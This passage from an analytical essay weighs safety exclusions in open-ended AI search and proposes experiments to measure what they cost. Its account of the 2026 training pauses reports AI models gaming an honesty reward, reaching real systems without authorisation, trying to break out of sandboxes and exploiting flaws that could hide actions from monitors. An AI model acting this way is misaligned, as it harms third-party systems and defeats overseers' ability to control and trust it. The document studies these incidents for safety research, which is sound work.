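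A rival may also open the class while the regulator waits. Suppose this happens with probability s, and the discovery is worth as much to the rival as it would have been to the laboratory. If we count all gains and losses, whoever receives them, the result is worth the same 10 points as opening the class now, so waiting is never worse. But for the laboratory, the rival gets the discovery while the hazard remains. Even if the laboratory counts the harm to others in full, waiting is worth 45 − 95s to it, which falls below 10 when s is above about 37%. Competition is therefore a better explanation of why laboratories resist exclusions than a reason for regulators to abandon them, provided that the rule can be extended to rivals too.

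### What can be undone at each point

Some harm from permitting a candidate is also easy to undo. If an agent wipes a simulated disk, the researchers can reset the simulation. They can't reset somebody else's real disk or make people forget a dangerous recipe. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The warnings may help those organisations limit the damage, but they don't undo the activity.

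The balance between the two mistakes changes along the five points at which an exclusion can act.

| Point | What the laboratory can undo if the exclusion was a mistake | What it can undo if permission was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | It can restart from a saved archive, but has to produce the missing candidates from scratch | It can delete an untested candidate, unless the text itself is dangerous and somebody has copied it |
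| Testing | It can run a stored candidate later | It can reset a simulation, but not reverse an action on a live system |
| Keeping | It can recreate a discarded candidate if it recorded the parent and the edit | It can delete its own copy, but not a stolen one |
| Building on | It can allow the candidate to breed later, though other lineages have a head start | It can trace and delete the descendants, along with anything useful in them |
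| Deploying | It can release the agent later, but users go without it in the meantime | It can shut down a service that it hosts, but not recall published code or reverse what the agent did |

Inside a well-sealed sandbox, a laboratory can largely undo either mistake until deployment. Reversibility therefore gives little reason to favour either side, and the laboratory can weigh the harm from each mistake as usual. The main exception is a candidate that is dangerous even as text, such as the design of a pathogen, because a single leak is permanent.

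The searcher bears the heavier burden of proof when deciding whether to deploy an agent. A laboratory that withholds an agent loses time, but one that publishes its code can never be sure of getting every copy back. When deciding whether to keep a candidate, the burden can fall on the other side, because deleting it without a record can't be undone. Someone who wants an archive destroyed should therefore have to show why secure storage isn't enough. This may be easy if the archive contains something thieves would want and the laboratory has a poor security record.

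### Asilomar

Biologists took a similar approach with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, including some that would put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under limits tied to containment.

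The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger its containment had to be. Containment could be physical, such as sealed rooms with filtered air, or biological, such as bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The participants advised against a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, even with the best containment then available.

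The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this model in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978 as evidence accumulated. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them inside a maximum-containment laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Containment let researchers test the hazard directly, which a complete ban would have prevented.

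Asilomar is a good precedent for limits that people can lift, but a weaker one for the safety of AI sandboxes. A weakened bacterium doesn't look for a way out of the laboratory, while capable AI agents have found several ways out of sandboxes. The hazard also proved much smaller than some scientists had feared, so the episode doesn't show how well the system would have worked if the evidence had been alarming. Most of the people who wrote the limits also did research that was subject to them, which may have made it easier to agree on relaxing them.

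### The training pauses of 2026

Two AI companies paused some of their training in 2026. They were using reinforcement learning, not open-ended search, but they were also building later systems on earlier ones. A training environment, the task and setting in which a model earns rewards, also resembles a search candidate that a safety rule might bar.

The clearest case of an undone mistake came before the pauses. In February, Anthropic saw signs that its model Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards dishonestly. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and added caveat after caveat to score well on a reward for honesty. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, to undo the mistake, Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved version of the model and changed the environments.

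Three other incidents were harder to undo. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access when it should not have. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained suspended pending manual review or a better classifier.

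These exclusions came with a condition for lifting them. Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as opportunities to cheat, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the option to reopen a class can be a weakness if people use it too quickly.

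Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let it cheat, then tested it in simulations where another language model generated the response to every tool call. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The simulations let Anthropic study the effects of environments it would normally exclude without letting the resulting model act on anything real. The company later acknowledged that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for it, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

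After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August. Some other work resumed under stricter controls.

A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, teams of agents in OpenAI's escape tests found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI reported no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired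 the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so the pause also benefited people outside OpenAI. But outsiders can't yet be sure how much safer OpenAI's own systems are. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found other vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this.

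Both companies therefore did research while they waited, which is what makes waiting valuable in the two-period example. Neither published an estimate of what it lost by pausing. Anthropic gave no figure for the suspended environments, and OpenAI gave none for the "great cost and delays to frontier research" it attributed to its new security standards. OpenAI did estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the model activity it covers, but that is a continuing requirement of the new safeguards, not a loss from the pause.

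The length of a pause is a poor measure of how much research was lost. A two-week pause set research back by less than two weeks if researchers did other useful work in the meantime, and by more if it delayed a much larger run. Without better figures, outsiders can see that the companies learned something from pausing but can't tell whether they could have learned it with less lost research. Each company also decided for itself when it had learned enough.

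### Should exclusions expire?

An expiry date can keep a temporary exclusion from becoming permanent. If the rule lapses unless somebody renews it, its supporters have to produce evidence again and can't rely on the rule already being in place. The date should depend on when the research will have results. If a study of the hazard takes nine months, a six-month ban ends before the results are available, and a five-year ban may continue long after.

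A ban that ends without learning can be worse than no ban. In the two-period example, such a ban loses 10 points without reducing the risk. If the possible loss were 600 instead of 500, opening the class after a year would be worth −10, so letting the ban lapse automatically would do harm.

It therefore makes sense to let an exclusion lapse automatically only where the laboratory could undo the consequences, as with tests in a sealed simulation. For irreversible steps, such as publishing the design of a self-spreading organism, a public decision based on new evidence could be required at the expiry date instead, and the exclusion would stay in force until that decision is made. The exclusion's supporters could still have to pay for the research, so that they don't gain from delay.

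The usual objection is that temporary bans persist. Officials who want to avoid blame have as much reason to keep a ban as to impose one. After a few years, the researchers who wanted to use the banned class may have moved on to other work, leaving few people to ask for a review.

An expiry date doesn't always solve this. In 1996, the US Congress attached a rule to its annual health spending bill that barred federal money for research in which human embryos are created or destroyed. The rule expires with each year's bill, but Congress has renewed it for more than a quarter of a century. Many supporters object to such research on moral grounds, however, so laboratory results were unlikely to change their minds. Bans have sometimes ended fairly quickly when the dispute was about facts. The voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted about seven months, and the pause on funding gain-of-function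 research lasted about three years.

Once customers depend on an agent, withdrawing it may be almost as hard politically as lifting an old ban, even if the laboratory could shut it down in a minute. A laboratory that calls a release reversible should therefore have to show that it would reverse it, for example by naming in advance the results that would make it do so.

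## What experiments could settle the question for each side?

A laboratory can name in advance the results that would make it withdraw an agent. People who disagree about exclusions can likewise name the results that would change their minds, whether they think an exclusion severely impairs a search or barely affects it. Existing software is good enough for most of the experiments they would need, but some of these would take hundreds of runs.

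### The selective discovery benchmark

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a test of selective discovery. It uses MAP-Elites, a search method that sorts candidates into niches and keeps the best one in each. The search has to find a high-scoring candidate for every niche on one list without ever finding one for any niche on a second list. They suggested building the test on an earlier system that evolves pictures, with a niche for each kind of object. For example, the search might have to produce convincing pictures of dogs but not of wolves. It would help to know that these two niches are close, because the offspring of a doglike picture may well look like wolves.

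This search is still allowed to test a picture and learn that it is a poor image of a wolf. In a simpler but stricter version of the benchmark, a search has to find as many new behaviours as it can without ever testing one that crashes into a wall, so it has to predict which ones will crash.

Nobody seems to have published a working version of either benchmark, but some robotics experiments come close. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022), a robot scores the safety of its position s by its distance from the dangerous area Ω, less a buffer β:

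ε(s) = (dist(s, Ω) − β) / (max dist − β)

If the nearest danger is 2 metres away, the buffer is 0.5 metres and no position is more than 5 metres from danger, the score is 1.5/4.5, or about 0.33. The robot tries a candidate only if a model of its movement predicts that the score will stay above zero. This check requires a map of the dangerous area, which an open-ended search usually lacks.

*Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016) counts the unsafe trials that a damaged humanoid robot makes while it learns to crawl. In runs of 30 trials, the safety-aware method made fewer than 10 unsafe ones for three kinds of damage and 14 for a fourth. It also found faster safe ways to crawl than the two methods it was compared with. However, only safe crawling counted as success, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of unsafe crawling.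 The method would also fail a benchmark that allows no unsafe trials.

A perfect score on selective discovery would show that a search can reach the wanted niches while avoiding the barred ones, but not what else it would have found without the rule. Finding that out requires running the search both with and without the rule.

### Forking a search

The basic experiment is to save a search at a checkpoint and continue it in three arms, each with the same budget:

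- The free arm has no exclusion.
- The exclusion arm bars the unsafe class.
- The random arm bars an equally large class that has nothing to do with safety.

Suppose the average score is 60 with unrestricted search, 45 when the safety rule excludes a class of candidates, and 57 when a random class of the same size is excluded. The safety rule has then lowered the score by 15 points, of which about 3 come from having fewer candidates and the other 12 from losing the particular candidates it removed. If the random arm had instead scored 46, nearly all the loss would come from having fewer candidates, and there would be little reason to think that dangerous candidates make unusually good stepping stones.

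The randomly barred class has to resemble the class barred for safety in everything except danger. If the safety rule bars related candidates together, rejecting scattered individuals at random will probably hinder the search too little for a fair comparison, because the search can submit a near-copy of a rejected candidate. Barring a few randomly chosen niches would be better, with a new draw for each checkpoint, since a single draw might happen to include an important stepping stone.

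Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest forking a search into copies that differ only in their random seeds, to see how far they drift apart by chance. Any effect of an exclusion has to be distinguished from this drift. Zhang and colleagues' matched comparisons also continued from shared checkpoints, but they measured safety and running costs on fixed tasks, not open-ended discovery.

The choice of checkpoint affects the answer. By the middle of a search, the archive may already contain harmless descendants of candidates that the rule would have barred. The exclusion arm then benefits from those descendants, so the rule appears to hinder discovery less than it would have from the beginning. A laboratory that wants to add a rule to a running search should fork it at its current state. One that wants to measure the rule's effect on discovery over a whole search should start all three arms from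 scratch. Either experiment needs many independent checkpoints, because a hundred forks of one archive only show what happens from that archive.

"Equal budget" also needs a definition. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) ran a close equivalent of the free and exclusion arms with self-copying computer programs. They compared unrestricted populations with ones in which they barred every mutation that made a program reproduce less well. The software could either undo a barred mutation, which left the population with less variation overall, or draw mutations until it got a permitted one, which made other kinds more common. Experimenters face the same choice when a filter rejects a candidate in an AI search, because they must decide whether the rejection uses up one of the allotted tests. The fairest common measure is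 probably total computation, including the filter's.

The unrestricted programs ended up significantly fitter whichever way the researchers barred the mutations. The best results became rarer under the restrictions, but in each restricted condition at least one population still matched the highest fitness among the unrestricted ones. Covert and colleagues also found that much higher or lower mutation rates reduced or eliminated the effect. These experiments barred mutations for their low fitness, not for any danger, so they are more useful as a model for the method than as an estimate of how much a safety rule would limit discovery.

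A full experiment would also vary the share of candidates barred, say 1%, 5% and 20%, and the length of the run. One long run can also supply the results for shorter runs if it records the best result so far after every test. If the gap between the free and exclusion arms closes over time, the exclusion mainly causes delay. If the gap keeps widening, the search is probably losing steps that later discoveries build on, as happens in the graph model when routes are long and few.

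### Following the lineages

Average scores don't show why an exclusion reduced discovery. To find out, researchers can trace the ancestors of each major discovery in the free arm and mark those that the exclusion would have barred. They can then look for an equivalent discovery in the exclusion arm. If there is one, the search reached it without the barred ancestors.

Current systems already keep most of the records these experiments need. *AgentDiscover* (2026) stores each candidate's ideas and lineage in a database that a coding agent can query while it directs the search. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) gives each search a fixed number of runs and its own archive, records the parent of every revised program, and assigns programs to niches. Programs with quite different code can do the same job, so the niches help determine whether two discoveries are equivalent.

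However, records of each program's parents can miss some of the influence. In *Kernel Autoresearch*, the prompt for a new program may include successful programs from other niches as inspiration. An idea from a barred candidate could spread this way without the candidate being recorded as an ancestor, so researchers would have to log inspirations too. They would also have to give each arm its own copy of any shared memory. Otherwise, information about methods allowed only in the free arm could reach the exclusion arm.

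Finding a barred ancestor in a discovery's lineage is weak evidence that the discovery needed it. If an exclusion bars a random 5% of candidates, a lineage of fifty steps has a 92% chance of including at least one barred candidate. The lineages of the most successful programs in Covert's 50 unrestricted populations contained 1,746 harmful mutations. According to Covert, 36 of these later combined with other mutations to become useful, and only 11 of those 36 were necessary for further evolution.

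The researchers separated the 11 from the rest by replaying evolution from just before and just after each of the 36 mutations, with further harmful mutations barred. In one case, all 20 populations that started with the mutation evolved the most complex function available, and none of the 20 that started without it did, which is strong evidence that the mutation was a necessary stepping stone. In another case, all 20 populations in both groups evolved the function, because the same two mutations could occur in the opposite order without harm. The harmful step would have looked necessary from the original lineage alone.

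For the other 25 mutations, the replays found no significant difference. That doesn't prove they were unimportant.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Suppose a laboratory runs six searches with an exclusion and six without, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the exclusion reduces the average score by 8 points, a standard significance test will miss the loss roughly three times in four. The laboratory could then report "no significant difference" and conclude that the exclusion does not lower scores. The fewer runs it did, the more likely it would be to get this convenient result.

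Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the same mistake in psychology. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant result. More data can't prove that a loss is exactly zero, because the measured difference always varies by chance. The practical alternative is to test whether the difference is smaller than the smallest one anybody would care about. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* credits the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann with this approach in 1954.

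Drug researchers use equivalence testing to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. For an exclusion, both sides first agree on an equivalence margin, say 5 points. The exclusion's supporters then have to show that the difference lies between −5 and +5. They do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it falls within that range.

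With 87 runs in each arm, the interval extends about 2.5 points above and below the measured loss. If the measured loss is 2 points, the interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5 and the supporters make their case. If it is 4 points, the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 and they do not. A standard test would also find the 4-point loss significant, but it would still be unclear whether the true loss was above or below the margin. With many more runs, a 2-point loss could be statistically significant too, but the supporters would still make their case because the loss would be within the range agreed to be negligible.

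The margin should depend on the decision the test informs, since a test is worth running only if its result could change what people do. Lakens suggests that researchers who have no practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their resources let them detect. That would be a bad rule in this dispute. A laboratory that had resources for only ten runs per arm would get a margin of about 15 points and could call a 10-point loss negligible because it had done so little testing.

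The same question applies to any report that a restriction left performance intact. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) compares ways of keeping language models safe while they improve themselves. One method restrains changes to the parts of the model involved in refusing harmful requests, which make up less than 2% of the internal features examined. Safety stayed above 95%, and capability improved as much as in unrestricted models. This is encouraging evidence that a restriction can leave performance intact, though the method restrained how a model changed rather than barring a class of candidates. The strength of the evidence depends on how large a loss in capability the measurements could have ruled out.

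### Which side needs more runs?

The number of runs needed for an equivalence test in each arm is roughly

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / (margin / standard deviation)²

where z₁ and z₂ reflect the error rates that the two sides will accept. For a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence and a 90% chance of confirming it when there is no real difference, both are 1.645. With a margin of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, n is 2 × 3.29² / 0.5², or about 87. The table gives this and other cases on the same assumptions, all by the usual normal approximation.

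| What somebody wants to show | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| The average changes by less than 5 points in either direction | 87 |
| The average falls by less than 5 points, and may rise by any amount | 69 |
| The average changes by less than 2 points in either direction | 542 |
| The average falls, when the true loss is 20 points | 6 |
| A breakthrough seen in 5% of runs has vanished | 200 |
| A breakthrough seen in 5% of runs still occurs at least half as often | 1,300 |

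If an exclusion greatly reduces the average result, its opponents have the easier task. Six runs per arm will usually reveal a 20-point loss (seven, with a correction for such small samples). Its supporters would need 69 or 87 runs per arm to show that any loss is below 5 points if there is no real loss, and about 190 if the real loss is 2 points.

Both sides need many runs to test claims about rare breakthroughs. With 200 runs in each arm, the free arm should produce about ten breakthroughs, and the exclusion arm should produce none if the exclusion has made them impossible. With only 20 runs in each, the free arm would produce about one, so finding none in the exclusion arm would be very weak evidence. Opponents therefore need more runs to show that a breakthrough has vanished than supporters need to show that the average has barely changed. Supporters need even more runs to show that the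 breakthrough still occurs nearly as often.

A test of averages can also miss the loss of a breakthrough. If a breakthrough adds 40 points in 5% of runs, losing it lowers the average by only 2 points, so the exclusion could easily pass with a margin of 5 points. The two sides should therefore agree on one margin for the average and another for the frequency of breakthroughs.

Running this many searches is impractical when each one is slow. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks per run, so three arms of 87 runs would need ten years of running time, although many runs could go in parallel. Forking the arms from shared checkpoints removes some of the noise from the comparison, because arms that start from the same good or bad checkpoint tend to score alike. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, about 44 checkpoints with one run per arm would be enough, instead of 87 runs per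 arm. Halving the standard deviation of the score would also reduce the number of runs needed to a quarter.

### Testing whether an exclusion works

An exclusion also has to prevent the hazard, and a record without accidents can look like stronger evidence of this than it is. Suppose a search causes an accident with probability p per run. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without an accident, the bound is about 1%, the same as for the 300 failed escape attempts in the earlier sandbox example.

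A rate just under 1% may still be too high, because a company that runs 500 searches a year could expect up to five accidents. The company would need 3,000 runs without an accident to bound the rate at 1 in 1,000, and 3 million to bound it at 1 in a million. One accident in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Related runs provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten forks from each of 30 checkpoints, and the results of forks from the same checkpoint have a correlation of 0.3. They then carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 81, independent runs, and the bound rises to 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of clustering when they examined 432 sets of programs under full testing. Fourteen unsafe programs remained in use, all from three lineages. For the same reason, they treat each starting point, rather than each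 generation, as one observation in their statistics. If every run relies on a filter with the same blind spot, even 300 runs from 300 checkpoints may reveal little about that blind spot.

An exclusion arm with no accidents doesn't show that the exclusion had any effect, either. If accidents happen in 1% of free runs, 300 free runs would produce only about three, and one time in twenty they would produce none. Testing the exclusion where the hazard is common takes fewer runs. If the hazard appears in 20% of free runs and the exclusion reduces this to 2%, about 60 runs per arm are enough to show that it helps.

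Self-improving agents may provide such conditions. Across 720 safety tests, *SEABench* (2026) reports significantly more failures in agents that had evolved than in agents that had not. It ran 80 tests for each combination of base model and evolving component. By the rule of three, even a combination with no failures could have a true failure rate of nearly 4%, so a benchmark of this size is better at finding hazards than at ruling them out.

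### When should each side concede?

Using the numbers above, the two sides could commit themselves in advance to something like this:

| Claim | What its supporters must show | What should make them concede | What nobody can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exclusion cripples the search | A loss of at least 20 points, and a much smaller one in the random arm if they blame the loss of dangerous candidates in particular | A loss below 5 points in the longest runs, with the main breakthroughs still appearing | Whether a far longer search would have lost more |
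| The exclusion costs little | A loss below 5 points, with breakthroughs still at least half as common | A loss clearly above 5 points, or a breakthrough that appears only in the free arm | The loss of discoveries that nobody can yet name |
| The exclusion works | A hazard that is common in the free arm and rare in the exclusion arm | A hazard that stays about as common, or returns by another route | Hazards too dangerous to allow in a free arm |
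| The exclusion is unnecessary | A rate of harm below an agreed limit in free runs with realistic access | A rate of harm clearly above that limit | Harm from agents more capable than today's |

A loss of 12 points would refute the claim that the exclusion has little effect on the search, but it would not prove that the exclusion severely impairs it. Such results may well be the most common, so neither side should treat disproving the other's claim as proof of its own.

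The last column limits what any experiment can settle, because a score fixed in advance can't fully credit a kind of discovery that nobody expected, and such discoveries are the main reason to run an open-ended search. Researchers could partly get around this by asking experts which products from all three arms are new and valuable, without telling them which arm each came from. But experts can also overlook a stepping stone of a kind they didn't expect, so the panel should also look at what later descends from each product.

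Experiments may be unable to test the most important hazards because the unrestricted arm would have to produce them. Nobody should evolve pathogens without restriction to measure how much discovery an exclusion prevents. This leaves supporters of the exclusion without direct evidence that it works, and opponents without direct evidence of what it removes.

### Harmless stand-ins

Experimenters can avoid this problem by forbidding something harmless that plays the same role in the search. They can use a wall in a simulator in place of a cliff, or a simulated computer full of worthless files in place of a real one. The unrestricted arm of the experiment can then break every rule without hurting anybody.

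The stand-in has to be connected to useful abilities in the same way as the real hazard. If researchers labelled every program with an odd number of lines "dangerous", barring those programs would be harmless, but it would act as a second random arm and reveal nothing about safety rules. In a simulated computer, however, an agent that learns to obtain administrator rights may also get better at installing tools and repairing faults. Barring such agents would test whether a search can keep the useful abilities without the dangerous one, which is much closer to the real dispute.

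People will still disagree about how closely a stand-in resembles the real hazard. Experimenters could therefore test several, some closely tied to useful abilities and others hardly at all. If the loss stays below the margin for all of them, the claim that a similar real exclusion would cause little loss becomes much more credible. If the losses range from 1 to 30 points, the dispute narrows to which stand-in the real hazard resembles, and specialists in the hazard may be able to answer that question.

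Ecoffet and colleagues propose a similar method for a different problem, the failures that appear when agents move from simulation to the real world. Researchers would evolve agents in a crude simulation, then test them in a more accurate one that represents reality. For POET's obstacle courses, this could be as simple as changing some physical constants. The same comparison could check whether results from a stand-in are reliable. If an exclusion causes a loss of 4 points in a crude version of the simulated computer and 15 in a more realistic one, neither figure is a reliable estimate for real systems.

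Stand-ins probably work worst for the most capable agents. An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it, and a weaker agent may be unable to find the dangerous route. If a test finds no danger, the reason could then be the agent's caution or its lack of ability, and either would be mistaken for an effect of the exclusion.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Even a well-designed experiment may not end the argument, because the losing side can say it tested the wrong thing. Each side could run a fair experiment and get the result it expects, because the two sides would prefer different tasks. People who believe exclusions severely limit search will prefer tasks like the deceptive mazes, where the only route leads through unpromising candidates, while people who believe exclusions hinder it only slightly will prefer tasks with many routes.

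In an adversarial collaboration, a practice that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, opponents design the test together before anyone sees a result. For an exclusion, they would write down the following:

- The tasks, with each side choosing some of them and making predictions for all.
- The barred class, the way of choosing the random class, and the point in the search at which both rules act.
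- The budget, the number of runs, and the margins for the average and for breakthroughs.
- The results that would make each side concede.

Both sides would agree on the exclusions and tasks in advance, and a neutral group would run the experiments or at least check the logs. Without that agreement, a laboratory could try ten exclusions on five tasks and publish only the comparison that suited it.

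The sides should also give numerical forecasts. If one predicts a loss of 2 points, the other predicts 25, and the result is 11, both were far off, though the first was closer. Over several experiments, outsiders could see whose forecasts were more accurate, even if no single result was decisive.

Opponents may still refuse to change their minds. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions for a large joint experiment. The results, published in 2025, went against some predictions of each theory, but neither camp gave up its theory. Such refusals matter less for exclusions, because the people who have to be persuaded are often not the ones arguing. A regulator can read the predictions, see which failed, and act without the losing side's agreement. The two sides could also agree in advance that the regulator will narrow the exclusion if the loss exceeds the margin,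 and that the laboratory will stop contesting it otherwise.
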